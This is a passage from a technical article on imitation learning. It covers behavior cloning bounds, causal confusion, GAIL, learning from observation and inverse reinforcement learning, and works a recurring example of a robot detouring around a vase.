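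DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training and can judge the situations the learner gets into. Some of this work can be done without the expert. Bagnell notes that Pomerleau dealt with the same problem in ALVINN partly by generating synthetic data.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound doesn't imply that cloning needs many more demonstrations as tasks get longer, as researchers had assumed for years. The bound starts from an error rate per step, whereas they looked at the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the expert's and learner's runs are identical up to the first departure. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whether it is measured on the expert's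 runs or the learner's, so moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds no penalty.

Minimizing the logarithmic loss given earlier keeps this chance small. If $J$ now stands for expected total reward, and no run can earn more than $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for finishing, a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If every step can earn 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length.

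This is compatible with the table above. A learner that makes a mistake on 1% of steps will still do badly over 100 steps. But longer demonstrations contain more examples of the same rule, so the same number of demonstrations should lead to a lower error rate per step.

The result has conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- It must use shared parameters across the steps of the task, as neural network policies normally do. With a separate policy for each step, the dependence on length returns.
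- The expert must not act at random. For experts who do, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations can still have to grow with the square of the length when every step carries reward, even if the learner can question the expert during training.

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari shooting game, the gap between clone and expert barely changed as runs got longer, when total reward was kept on the same scale. On a third task, completing strings of brackets, the clone did worse as the strings got longer. The researchers attribute this to the task itself, since longer strings require a more complex policy.

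The expert in these tests was a neural network, and the learner had the same architecture, so the first condition was sure to hold. It may not hold when the demonstrator is human. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best policy available to the learner makes some errors at each step, the bound for the simplest form of cloning depends on the length again. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, a 2025 paper on this case, also describes errors that grow with the square of the length as a problem for cloning, and turns to methods in which the learner interacts with its environment.

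Questioning the expert can also help for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A cloner needs many demonstrations to learn that rule, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction.

### Why continuous actions are harder

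The results so far measure error by how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. This works for a choice between left and right, but not for a steering angle, where the learner will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If an error of one millimeter grew by 10% at each step, for instance, it would reach about 12 centimeters after 50 steps and nearly 14 meters after 100.

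This can happen even in systems that seem easy to control. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the system is *stable*, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast with or without the expert steering, and that the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. Even so, for some such systems, any smooth policy without randomness does exponentially worse when it runs than its error on the expert's data would suggest.

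The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the expert's actions. A learner that does match them risks applying corrections that suit the wrong system, and each correction then makes the next deviation bigger. The result holds for any method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice.

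Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around this problem. One is *action chunking*, already common in robotics, in which the policy picks several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. They tested this on a simulated version of their difficult system. A policy trained by ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise and can represent several ways of acting, did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time. Sending the system no commands led to larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and this eventually beat every learned policy.

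Chunking replays a short sequence of actions without checking the state between them, and replay is the method that broke the vase. On the slippery grid, checking the state after each move saved the robot because the demonstrated action for that state was correct. But in a stable system, small errors shrink without correction, and a slightly wrong policy that keeps reacting to them can make them worse.

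The buildup of error also depends on the demonstrations. Simple cloning accumulates little error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states around the expert's path and the expert's actions keep the system stable. Without such data, in a system that is not stable by itself, any method that learns only from demonstrations will have errors that grow exponentially in some cases.

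These are worst cases, and cloning has often done better in practice. Zisselman and colleagues point out that, with suitable network architectures, cloning can learn complex tasks from a modest number of demonstrations. They think the bigger remaining need for data comes from variation between tasks.

### Causal confusion

A cloner can also predict the expert's actions well in the recordings but fail when it acts, because it relies on the wrong cue. The standard example is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings that show the light may learn to brake when the light is on. When that policy drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only if the car is already braking. De Haan and colleagues named this problem *causal confusion* in 2019.

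The driver's previous action is a cue of the same kind. Suppose that in a 100-step recording, the driver brakes once for a pedestrian and later releases the brake. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets 98 of the 100 steps right, but if it drives the car itself and starts with the brake off, it will never brake. A policy that brakes in response to the pedestrian, but presses and releases the brake two steps late, gets only 96 right, even though it is much safer.

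Giving a cloner more information can therefore make it worse. In the Mario experiment, the policy's inputs included its last six actions. Ross and colleagues say the policy got stuck because of missing data rather than because it saw its past actions, but the two problems can be hard to tell apart, since both produce a policy that does well on recordings and then fails to respond when it should.

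Recording more similar drives may not help much, because the light would come on with the braking in those too. DAgger can help, because when the learner's car rolls toward a pedestrian with the light off, the expert says to brake, so the new data contain the right action without the misleading cue. Foster and colleagues cite de Haan's work as one sign that cloning is unstable in practice, and say that the assumptions in current theory are often too coarse to explain such problems.

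### Matching where the expert spends its time

Another way to address drift is to let the learner practice and reward it for staying in states the expert would visit. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's method for matching the expert's state-action occupancy, does this by training two models in turn. The *discriminator* is a classifier that estimates whether a state-action pair came from the expert or the learner. The policy practices with a reward that is higher for pairs the discriminator rates as more likely to be the expert's. The discriminator then trains again on the learner's new behavior.

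Burnwal and colleagues give the output of an ideal discriminator, $c^*$, and a reward based on it:

$$c^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}, \qquad r(s,a) = \log\frac{c^*(s,a)}{1-c^*(s,a)} = \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancies of the expert and the learner. Suppose that during training the robot on the vase grid takes the detour in a third of its runs and the short route in the rest. Going up from the bottom left square makes up 0.09 of the expert's behavior and 0.03 of the robot's, so the discriminator's output is 0.75 and the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The expert never goes up from the center square, so the ideal output for that move is 0 and the reward has no lower limit. The robot learns to avoid the center without any information about why the expert did. Once the occupancies match, the discriminator can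 do no better than chance, and the reward is 0 everywhere on the route.

Training on this reward minimizes a measure of mismatch called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Freund and colleagues describe GAIL itself as minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. Both divergences are zero only when the two occupancies are identical.

Cloning fits each action separately, whereas this reward adds up over the whole run. A learner that has strayed from the demonstrations can therefore get more reward by returning to them, even if none of them shows how. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) write in *SR-Reward* that matching the states as well as the actions helps keep the policy close to the demonstrations. Unlike DAgger, GAIL doesn't need the expert after the recording is finished, and later methods of this type can work with very few recordings. Freund and colleagues report strong results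 on standard simulated tasks from a single expert trajectory.

In exchange, the learner has to practice, because its occupancy changes whenever its policy does, and it can sample the new occupancy only by running the policy. Azad and colleagues point out that this is impractical where exploration is expensive or dangerous, as in robotics and healthcare. Training two models against each other is also often unstable. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues, 2022) adds that such training gives no reliable sign of when to stop, which matters if the user has no true reward for choosing the best policy.

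Some later methods learn without practice. SR-Reward estimates from the recordings how often the expert visits each state and action, then uses this estimate as a reward for learning from fixed data. Its results were competitive with cloning and with methods given the true reward. Another group of methods, known as DICE, estimates the ratio between the two occupancies. Freund and colleagues note that recent work has questioned the apparent advantage of DICE over cloning when neither uses practice.

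### Learning from states alone

A video usually shows what happened without recording the actions. Boborzi and colleagues give the example of traffic filmed from above, which shows where the cars went but not how the drivers used the throttle or the steering wheel. Cloning can't use such a recording directly, because the recording contains no actions to learn to predict.

One solution is to infer the missing actions. In a method by Torabi and colleagues, described in the Burnwal survey, the agent first tries out actions to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which estimates the action that leads from one state to the next. It then labels the demonstration with these estimates and clones the labeled version. The robot on the vase grid would learn from its own moves that getting from the bottom middle to the bottom left takes a move to the left. Like cloning, this method is prone to drift, and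 wrong labels make the drift worse. The exploration can also be long or risky. A variant by Edwards and colleagues needs less exploration. The agent first sorts the demonstrated transitions into a small number of unnamed actions and learns when to use each, then practices just enough to match them to real actions. This variant may not suit tasks with a large or continuous range of actions.

The other main solution is to adapt GAIL so that the discriminator sees a state and the next state instead of a state and an action. The policy has to discover actions that produce transitions similar to the expert's. Comparing single states would not be enough to determine the direction of movement. Burnwal and colleagues point out that an agent going counterclockwise around a circle can spend the same share of time at every point as an expert going clockwise.

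Most of these methods inherit GAIL's unstable training. Boborzi and colleagues avoid this by first learning how likely the expert is to move from each state to each next state. They could do this with as little as one expert trajectory. The learner also builds models of what its own actions do. Combining these models with the expert's transition probabilities gives the learner a reward and an estimate of how far its transitions still are from the expert's, so the user can pick the best policy without knowing the true reward.

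Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, gave the first algorithm for this setting that provably gets close to the best result with only a moderate (polynomial) amount of data. Like Ross and Bagnell's first remedy, it trains a separate policy for each time step, training each one to make the learner's observations resemble the expert's.

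If the agent can't practice, it needs a second set of recordings. The survey covers several methods that combine the expert's states with recordings of the learner's own body in action. The learner's recordings can be of any quality and include its actions, so the agent can learn from them what its actions do and use that to reach the states the expert reached.

Other methods turn the demonstration into a series of target states. One part of the policy picks the next state from the demonstration, and a goal-conditioned controller, like those in the previous section, moves the agent there. For the robot, the targets would be the bottom left, middle left, top left and top middle squares, so it would keep to the detour even if its wheels slipped. The controller can learn from any data about the robot's movements and can be reused for other tasks. In a version by Lee and colleagues, the agent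 can skip states it cannot reach, which is useful when the demonstrator has a different body. Errors can still build up if the policy picks poor targets.

Ordinary video adds the problem of viewpoint, because it shows the demonstrator from outside. Sermanet and colleagues filmed the same actions from several angles at once. They trained an encoder to give similar codes to different views of the same moment, and different codes to nearby moments that look alike but differ in what is happening. They then rewarded the robot according to how close its code was to the demonstrator's. Burnwal and colleagues report that many methods still need someone to trim irrelevant footage or work only with small changes in camera angle, so learning from the mass of internet video remains an open problem.

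They also criticize how the field measures success. Most studies compare the total reward that the learner and the expert earn, but a learner can earn a similar total while behaving differently. On the vase grid, discounting gives a robot that drives through the vase a higher score than the demonstrator, so this measure would rate the robot an excellent imitator even though it ignored the demonstration.

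## What does inverse reinforcement learning take from a demonstration?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator had a reason for the detour on the vase grid, which would be a mistake if only reaching the goal counted. It looks for a reward that would make the detour a good choice, and the agent then learns to maximize that reward. The reward is often for states, such as a penalty for a broken vase, so, like a target state, it lets the agent choose its own route.

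Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving to explain the appeal. They could drive competently but doubted they could write down a reward for driving well, because it would need exact weights for following distance, speed, lane choice and many other factors.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features and $w$ their unknown weights. For each policy, they add up the features over a run, with the usual discount:

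$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\right]$$

The policy's expected total reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's totals earns as much reward as the demonstrator without knowing what the demonstrator wanted.

The vase grid can be described with two features, one that is 1 when the robot is at the goal and another that is 1 when it is on the vase's square. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route has discounted totals of 8.1 for the goal and 0.9 for the vase's square, and the detour has 6.56 and 0. The detour has a higher total reward only if the penalty for a step on the vase's square is more than 1.71 times the reward for a step at the goal.

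The algorithm looks for suitable weights in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights (a vector of length at most 1) that put the demonstrator ahead of every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

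If the first policy is the short route, the search goes like this:

| Round | Weight on the goal | Weight on the vase's square | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.86 | −0.50 | Stay away from both squares |
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.99 | Take a detour on either side |

The algorithm's first guess is that the demonstrator dislikes the goal, because the detour reaches it later and so spends less time there. Acting on this guess, the robot avoids the goal altogether, which shows that the guess was wrong. The second guess leads the robot to take a detour, but it may go around the right side instead of the left. The algorithm would then stop, because both detours have the same feature totals.

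In general, the algorithm returns several policies, and the user can pick one or have the agent choose one at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations needed depend on the number of features, not the number of states. A task that a few features describe well therefore needs far fewer of both than it would if they depended on the number of states.

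They tested the method in a driving simulator, with a two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles. The learner reproduced the character of all five, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.08 for the careful driver and 0.23 for the one who aimed at other cars. But for a third driver, who stayed in the middle lane and was supposed to be indifferent to collisions, the weight was slightly positive, at 0.009.

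The guarantee covers the learner's performance but not the weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" in this algorithm as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from every policy found so far, much like the discriminator in GAIL.

### A demonstrator who usually chooses well

Feature matching leaves a choice open, because many mixtures of policies can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over routes that matches the demonstrated totals and shows no other preference. When moves have certain results, the probability of a route $\zeta$ is

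$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features along the route, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This describes a *noisily rational* demonstrator, who usually picks good routes but sometimes picks worse ones. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

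The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. To improve its current weights, it follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, which for an average demonstration is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\,f_\zeta$$

The first term is the average of the demonstrated feature totals, and the second is the average predicted under the current weights. If the demonstrators encounter a feature less often than predicted, its weight goes down. At the best weights the two terms are equal, so the method still matches the demonstrated feature averages.

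Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. Their road map had more than 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. Given the start and end of a trip that was not in the training data, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's route in 53% of cases. The fastest route matched that closely in 43%.

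### What one detour reveals about the vase

The same model can show how much can be learned about the vase from a single demonstration. Nine routes on the grid lead to the goal without visiting any square twice. Suppose the demonstrator chooses among these and does not discount future rewards. The table gives the probability of three of these routes under each of three possible rewards. The other six routes are longer than the short route and also pass through the center.

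| Reward | Short route | Left detour | Right detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | 54% | 7% | 7% |
| −1 per step and −4 for entering the vase's square | 6% | 45% | 45% |
| −1 per step and +2 for each square in the left column | 1% | 75% | 0.2% |

The person in the example took the left detour. That choice is about 6.2 times as likely with the vase penalty as with the step cost alone, so it multiplies the odds of the penalty by that factor. An observer who considered only the first two rewards and initially gave the penalty a 10% probability would now give it 41%. A second left detour would raise that to 81%.

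The gradient also lowers the weight on the vase's square. With only the step cost, the model predicts 0.85 visits to that square per run, while the demonstrator made none, so the weight falls. At a penalty of 4, the model still predicts 0.10 visits, so the weight keeps falling. No finite penalty brings the prediction to zero, so the learner needs some limit on the size of the weights. The optimization that Ziebart and colleagues used has this limiting effect.

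The observer also learns little about the size of the penalty from one detour. Even with an infinite penalty, the demonstrator would have only a 50% chance of taking the left detour, because the right detour is just as good. The observer can therefore hardly distinguish a penalty of 4 from a rule that the vase must never break. Some related methods infer such rules directly as constraints.

The third reward, a preference for the left side of the room, is a bigger problem because it explains the detour better than the vase penalty does. An observer who still infers the vase penalty is relying on prior beliefs about what people value. More varied demonstrations would help. If the person next goes around the right side, the two detours together are almost 150 times as likely under the vase penalty as under the preference for the left.

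### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

Some alternatives remain possible however many times the person repeats the task. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* deals with such cases by preferring rewards that separate the observed policy from others as clearly as possible. The noisily rational model rules out the zero reward if the demonstrator favors some routes, but it does not rule out *potential shaping*. This changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

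$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The function $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state. Over a run, the agent's gain on entering a state cancels its loss on leaving it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount depends on the starting state, not the agent's actions, so the best policy stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that, apart from rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends this to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

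Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much ambiguity remains for a noisily rational demonstrator in one known environment. Even if the observer knows the whole policy exactly, any function $v$ of the state gives a reward that fits:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how random the demonstrator's choices are, and $v(s)$ is the total reward the demonstrator expects to earn from state $s$ onward, including a bonus for randomness. The policy gives no direct information about $v$, so the observer could freely choose its value in each of the vase grid's 17 states (eight with the vase whole and nine with it broken).

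Setting them all to zero leaves $\lambda\log\pi(a \mid s)$, a reward for doing what the demonstrator would do. This reward works perfectly on the original grid. If someone moves the vase to the middle left square, a robot with this reward and no other information still earns the most by going left and then up, into the vase. A robot with a penalty for breaking the vase would drive through the empty center. Both rewards explain the original behavior equally well, but only the penalty is useful after the vase moves.

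SR-Reward, the visit-based reward of Azad and colleagues, is deliberately close to the first kind. They train it to be lower for slightly altered versions of the demonstrated states and actions. This keeps the agent near behavior whose consequences appear in the recordings, but the reward is not designed to capture why the expert behaved that way.

A second environment can resolve the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that if two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors or different dynamics, their policies usually determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the exception occurs when shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward, which would then fit both demonstrators.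 *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that observing experts can never determine the constant, which does not affect behavior.

The two environments also have to differ enough. Cao and colleagues point out that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward. A useful second demonstration on the grid would therefore have the vase somewhere else, rather than repeat the same detour.

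### Rewards on states alone

A user may have demonstrations from only one environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled this case by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. A shaped reward usually depends on the action, because the action determines the next state, so this restriction removes most of the shaping. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a further condition, the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant and leads to the same best policy as the true reward under any dynamics. They also proved the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

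The condition is that all states are *linked* to each other. Two states are linked if there is a third state from which the agent can reach either one in a single move, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The vase grid fails this test if every move takes the robot to a different square. Suppose the squares are colored like a checkerboard, with the start and the goal the same color, and $\gamma = 0.9$. We can add 0.9 to the reward of every square of that color except the goal, and subtract 1 from the reward of every square of the other color. The discounted penalty on the next move cancels each bonus, so the change doesn't affect the robot's decisions. But if the robot can wait in place, it can collect the bonus forever. With a reward of 1 for each step at the goal, waiting at the start has a discounted total of 9 and the short route only 8.1, so the robot never leaves. Demonstrations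 would have ruled this reward out if the demonstrator could have waited but moved anyway.

Cao and colleagues found that linked states alone are not enough to reveal an agent's preferences. If the agent has only one action and its results are random, all the states can be linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about what it prefers. They proved that linked states are necessary and sufficient when each action always has the same result in a given state, or when there are enough actions with sufficiently different effects.

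The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state, including those where the vase is already broken. In those states, a person who cares about the vase would take the short route, while a person who dislikes the center square would still go around. The single detour doesn't cover those states, so a reward on states could still penalize the wrong feature.

To learn such a reward, Fu and colleagues train a policy and a discriminator in turn, as GAIL does, but give the discriminator a fixed form:

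$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) splits its learned function $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping term $h$. Once the learned policy matches the expert's, GAIL's discriminator can't distinguish the two, so it is no use as a reward in a new environment. At that point, AIRL's $f$ equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert's policy gives to an action. If the environment is deterministic and the method's other conditions hold, $g$ is the true reward and $h$ is the value of each state, both up to a constant. The user can then discard $h$ and train a new policy on $g$.

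Fu and colleagues tested this method, called AIRL, by learning a reward in one environment and training an agent on it in another. On small random problems with 16 states, a reward that depended only on states matched the true one and still worked perfectly after they changed the dynamics. A reward that depended on both states and actions led to behavior only slightly better than random. In a maze, the demonstrator had to pass a wall on the left side, and they then moved the opening to the right. Only the agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently, while the others kept trying the blocked route.

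In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forward had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. An agent trained on a reward that AIRL had learned as a function of state turned its body around and crawled with its back legs, scoring 130. A policy copied with GAIL did not move forward and scored −59. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the learned reward transferred far better than the copied behavior but still produced less than half the true reward's score.

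Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that learned from demonstrations what makes a good foothold. Because it learned a cost for footsteps rather than a fixed path, it could plan its steps on different terrain.

A reward that depends only on states cannot directly penalize an action, such as using too much force, so it cannot distinguish between ways of doing a task that produce the same states, even when the difference matters. In a simulated running task where the environment did not change, AIRL scored 892 with a reward based only on states and 1,840 with one that also depended on actions. On a swimming task, the two scores were almost equal.

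### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every inference so far depends on assumptions about how the person turns a reward into behavior. The 6.2-fold increase in the odds of a vase penalty, for example, depends on how careless the observer assumes the person is. The same detour multiplies the odds by 30 if the observer assumes that reward differences affect the person's choices twice as strongly, and by only 3 if half as strongly. An observer who thinks a careless person is careful will therefore infer too much from an accident.

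Random mistakes tend to average out over many demonstrations, but consistent mistakes do not. A person who wrongly believes that the center is blocked will go around it every time. With each detour, a model that allows only for random errors will assign a higher probability to the mistaken explanation that the person dislikes something about the center.

The inferred penalty also depends on the assumed discount factor. Suppose the demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.5, earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 1 on entering the vase's square. The demonstrator takes the detour, because at that discount factor any penalty above 0.75 justifies it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the penalty must be above 1.71, and might settle on 2. A robot that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 2 also takes this detour, so the demonstrated case doesn't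 reveal the error. But if the only way around the vase takes six steps, the robot drives through the vase, because it would need a penalty above 3.10 to justify going around. The demonstrator would go around, because their penalty of 1 is above the 0.94 they would need.

Two reasonable models of a noisy demonstrator can assign different probabilities to the same behavior. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Their model compares whole routes and gives each a probability of one third. A model in which the driver chooses one turn at a time gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each. An observer using the second model would be less surprised to see a driver take the separate route, and would draw a weaker conclusion about the driver's reasons.

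Demonstrations are also harder to interpret when actions have uncertain results. Ziebart and colleagues handle this case with an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on the demonstrator's behavior. That may be reasonable for taxi routes, but on a slippery floor a person might go around the vase to avoid slipping into it, even if they would pass close to it on a dry floor.

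## When do matching states and matching actions come to the same thing?

On the vase grid, a robot that passes through the demonstrated squares in the demonstrated order also makes the demonstrated moves, because only one move leads from each square to the next. Matching states is then the same as matching actions. The two differ if the learner ignores the order of the states, or if several actions have the same effect.

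### A patrol around a ring

An occupancy measure over states and actions determines the policy by simple division:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}$$

If the robot on the vase grid spends 0.10 of its discounted time on the starting square, 0.07 going up and 0.03 going left, then it goes left from there 0.03/0.10 = 30% of the time. For a square it never visits, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the policy there could be anything.

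An occupancy measure over states alone has no actions to divide by. Suppose a guard patrols four rooms arranged in a ring and starts each shift in a random room. A guard who always goes clockwise spends 25% of the time in each room, and so does one who always goes counterclockwise. Averaged over shifts, even a guard who never leaves the first room has the same occupancy. Only the transitions differ. (If every shift began in the same room, discounting would reveal the direction. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next room clockwise would get 26% of a clockwise patrol and 21% of a counterclockwise one.)

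In *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared matching pairs of consecutive states with matching single states on simulated robots. On a two-legged running robot, matching pairs scored 3,955 and matching single states scored 2,897. On a one-legged hopping robot, both scored about 1,020.

Even state-action occupancy identifies a policy only if the policy has no memory. Suppose one guard tosses a coin at the start of each shift to choose a direction and keeps to it, while another tosses a coin in every room. Over many shifts, both spend 12.5% of their time going clockwise from each room and 12.5% going counterclockwise. The formula above returns the second guard's policy in both cases, so a learner that matched the steady guard's occupancy could wander back and forth. Without discounting, there may be no memoryless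 policy with the same occupancy. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives the example of a policy that chooses at random on its first step and takes the same fixed action on every later step.

### What remains after matching transitions

Yang and colleagues worked out how much a learner can miss by matching transitions instead of actions. They assume the learner and the expert share an environment, and measure mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p \parallel q)$, the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$.

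Take the occupancy of a state, an action and the next state together. It can be written in two ways:

$$\rho(s,a,s') = \rho(s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,a) = \rho(s,s')\,\rho(a \mid s,s')$$

The last factor, $\rho(a \mid s,s')$, is the probability that action $a$ was the cause of a given transition. When we compare the learner with the expert using the first version, $T$ is the same for both and cancels, which leaves the divergence over states and actions. With the second version, the logarithm of the product becomes a sum of two divergences. Both versions describe the same quantity, so

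$$D\big(\rho_\pi(s,a) \parallel \rho_E(s,a)\big) = D\big(\rho_\pi(s,s') \parallel \rho_E(s,s')\big) + D\big(\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s') \parallel \rho_E(a \mid s,s')\big)$$

Yang and colleagues call the last term the *inverse dynamics disagreement*. No term can be negative, so a learner that matches the expert's states and actions exactly must also match its transitions. The reverse holds only if the last term is zero.

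The divergence over transitions splits in the same way, into a mismatch in the states visited and a mismatch in which state comes next. The table applies this to two cases. In the first, an expert guard goes clockwise 90% of the time and the learner 10%. In the second, a robot moves a box back and forth between two marks by pushing or carrying it, and the state records only which mark the box is on. The expert carries the box 90% of the time and the learner 50%.

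| | States visited | Which state comes next | Which action caused it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard on the ring | 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Robot with the box | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A learner that matches transitions would correct the guard's mistake but would not detect differences in how the robot moves the box. That is acceptable if the person cares only where the box is. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* takes this view, since it aims for the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the expert. But if the box contains glasses, or if pushing it scratches the floor, the person also has a reason to care how the robot moves it, which the transitions don't show.

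The derivation doesn't work if the learner and the expert have different bodies, because $T$ no longer cancels and the expert's actions may have no counterpart in the learner. *Co-Imitation* (Rajani, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) therefore matches only states when transferring human walking, jogging and kicking to a simulated humanoid. It compares the two bodies through shared features and adjusts the humanoid's body as well as its policy to match the human more closely.

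### One possible cause for each transition

Matching states and matching actions are equivalent in a shared environment when only one action can produce each transition. The action can then be inferred from the pair of states, and the inverse dynamics disagreement is zero. Yang and colleagues tested this on a grid where a robot could have several ways to reach the next square, such as walking or jumping. With one action per move, GAIL and a version of it that matches state transitions earned the same reward. The difference in reward grew as the researchers added more actions.

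Researchers disagree about how often real tasks meet this condition. Yang and colleagues think most do not, and point out that countless combinations of joint forces can produce the same change in a robotic hand's pose. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, reply that a robot controlled by joint torques nearly always meets it. Their argument uses the standard equation of motion,

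$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + G(q) = u$$

where $q$ holds the joint positions, $u$ the torques, $M$ the robot's inertia, and the other two terms the effects of its own motion and of gravity. Two states a moment apart give the positions and velocities, and so the acceleration $\ddot q$. Everything on the left is then known, which leaves only one possible $u$, up to a small error from the length of the time step. They extend the result to environments with a small amount of randomness.

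These views are compatible because they describe the state differently. The torques can be worked out from the position and velocity of every joint, but not from the pose of the hand alone. When the arm touches something, even the full joint state may not determine the torques, because the equation has no term for contact. For example, an arm pressing against a solid wall stays still whether it presses gently or hard.

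The experiments are harder to reconcile. Both groups compared GAIL with its version for transitions on a hopping robot and a running robot.

| Task | Study | With actions | Transitions only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | Yang and colleagues | 3,250 | 1,021 | 3,646 |
| Hopping | Cheng and colleagues | 3,230 | 3,252 | 3,492 |
| Running | Yang and colleagues | 6,279 | 3,955 | 5,989 |
| Running | Cheng and colleagues | 3,270 | 3,382 | 4,993 |

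Cheng and colleagues attribute the earlier gap to unstable training and to details such as whether the networks' inputs were normalized. Their hopping result supports this, because both methods came close to the expert. Their running result is weaker evidence, because both methods did poorly. Yang and colleagues' own method, which aimed to reduce the disagreement, scored 3,301 on hopping. But it works partly by rewarding varied behavior, which could also have helped by improving exploration.

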